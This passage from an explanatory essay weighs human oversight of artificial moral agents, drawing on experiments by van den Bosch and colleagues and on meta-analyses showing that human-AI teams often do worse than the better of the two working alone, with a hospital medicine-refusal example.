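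The measure of moral control failed because participants' decisions had no detectable relation to the values they had stated, even when they worked alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their short, abstract questions didn't make people think deeply enough. The researchers also used the answers to program each participant's robot partner, so the failure is a problem for prior instruction as well as for the measurement. If people's answers don't predict their own decisions, a machine that follows those answers can't be relied on to act as they would.

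### When a human partner makes the result worse

Defenders of AMAs can reply that human oversight is often slow, inattentive or nominal, and the experiments partly support them. Simulated patients deteriorated while they waited for a person. In the fire simulation, people took over only 27% of the decisions that the researchers judged they should have taken over from the more autonomous robot. Two of the health workers left patients with the program without reading its explanations. In a real hospital, these workers might have become the program's "moral crumple zone", blamed for decisions they had hardly looked at.

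Research on other tasks raises a more general doubt about teams. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, according to a summary of the results in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

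The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One reason may be that people can't always tell when to defer to the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research by Agarwal and colleagues in which people discounted AI advice that was right.

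The type of task also mattered. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when teams made decisions, gains when they created content, and no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023. It also describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which teams did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks. The study used cases unlike those the AI had learned from, where one might expect a person to help most.

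Even with newer AI, human-AI teams do worse on average than the better of the two working alone. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself automatically, reported that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. Results varied greatly between studies, so these averages are a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

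These findings fit van den Bosch and colleagues' results better than they seem to, because their program did not clearly outperform the participants, so a person's involvement was less likely to lower its performance. A hospital should therefore find out how well its nurses and its robot each perform alone before deciding how they should work together. If the nurses would wrongly accept 20 refusals of medicine a year and the robot only 5, a team that wrongly accepted 9 would make 11 fewer errors than the nurses alone but 4 more than the robot alone.

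The hospital might still prefer the team. The meta-analyses cover tasks on which researchers can score performance, and it is hard to score how well someone handles a competent patient's refusal. Patients may also want a person who can explain the decision and be persuaded to change it. But if the hospital keeps a nurse in charge for these reasons, it should admit that some patients may be worse off and give her enough time to do more than approve the robot's decisions.

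Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that machines could track how busy their partners are, perhaps through physiological measurements. A robot might then save its explanations for a quiet moment, or leave more decisions to a nurse who could handle them. This could make her oversight more meaningful, but the robot would have to monitor her all day, and her manager might want to see the results.
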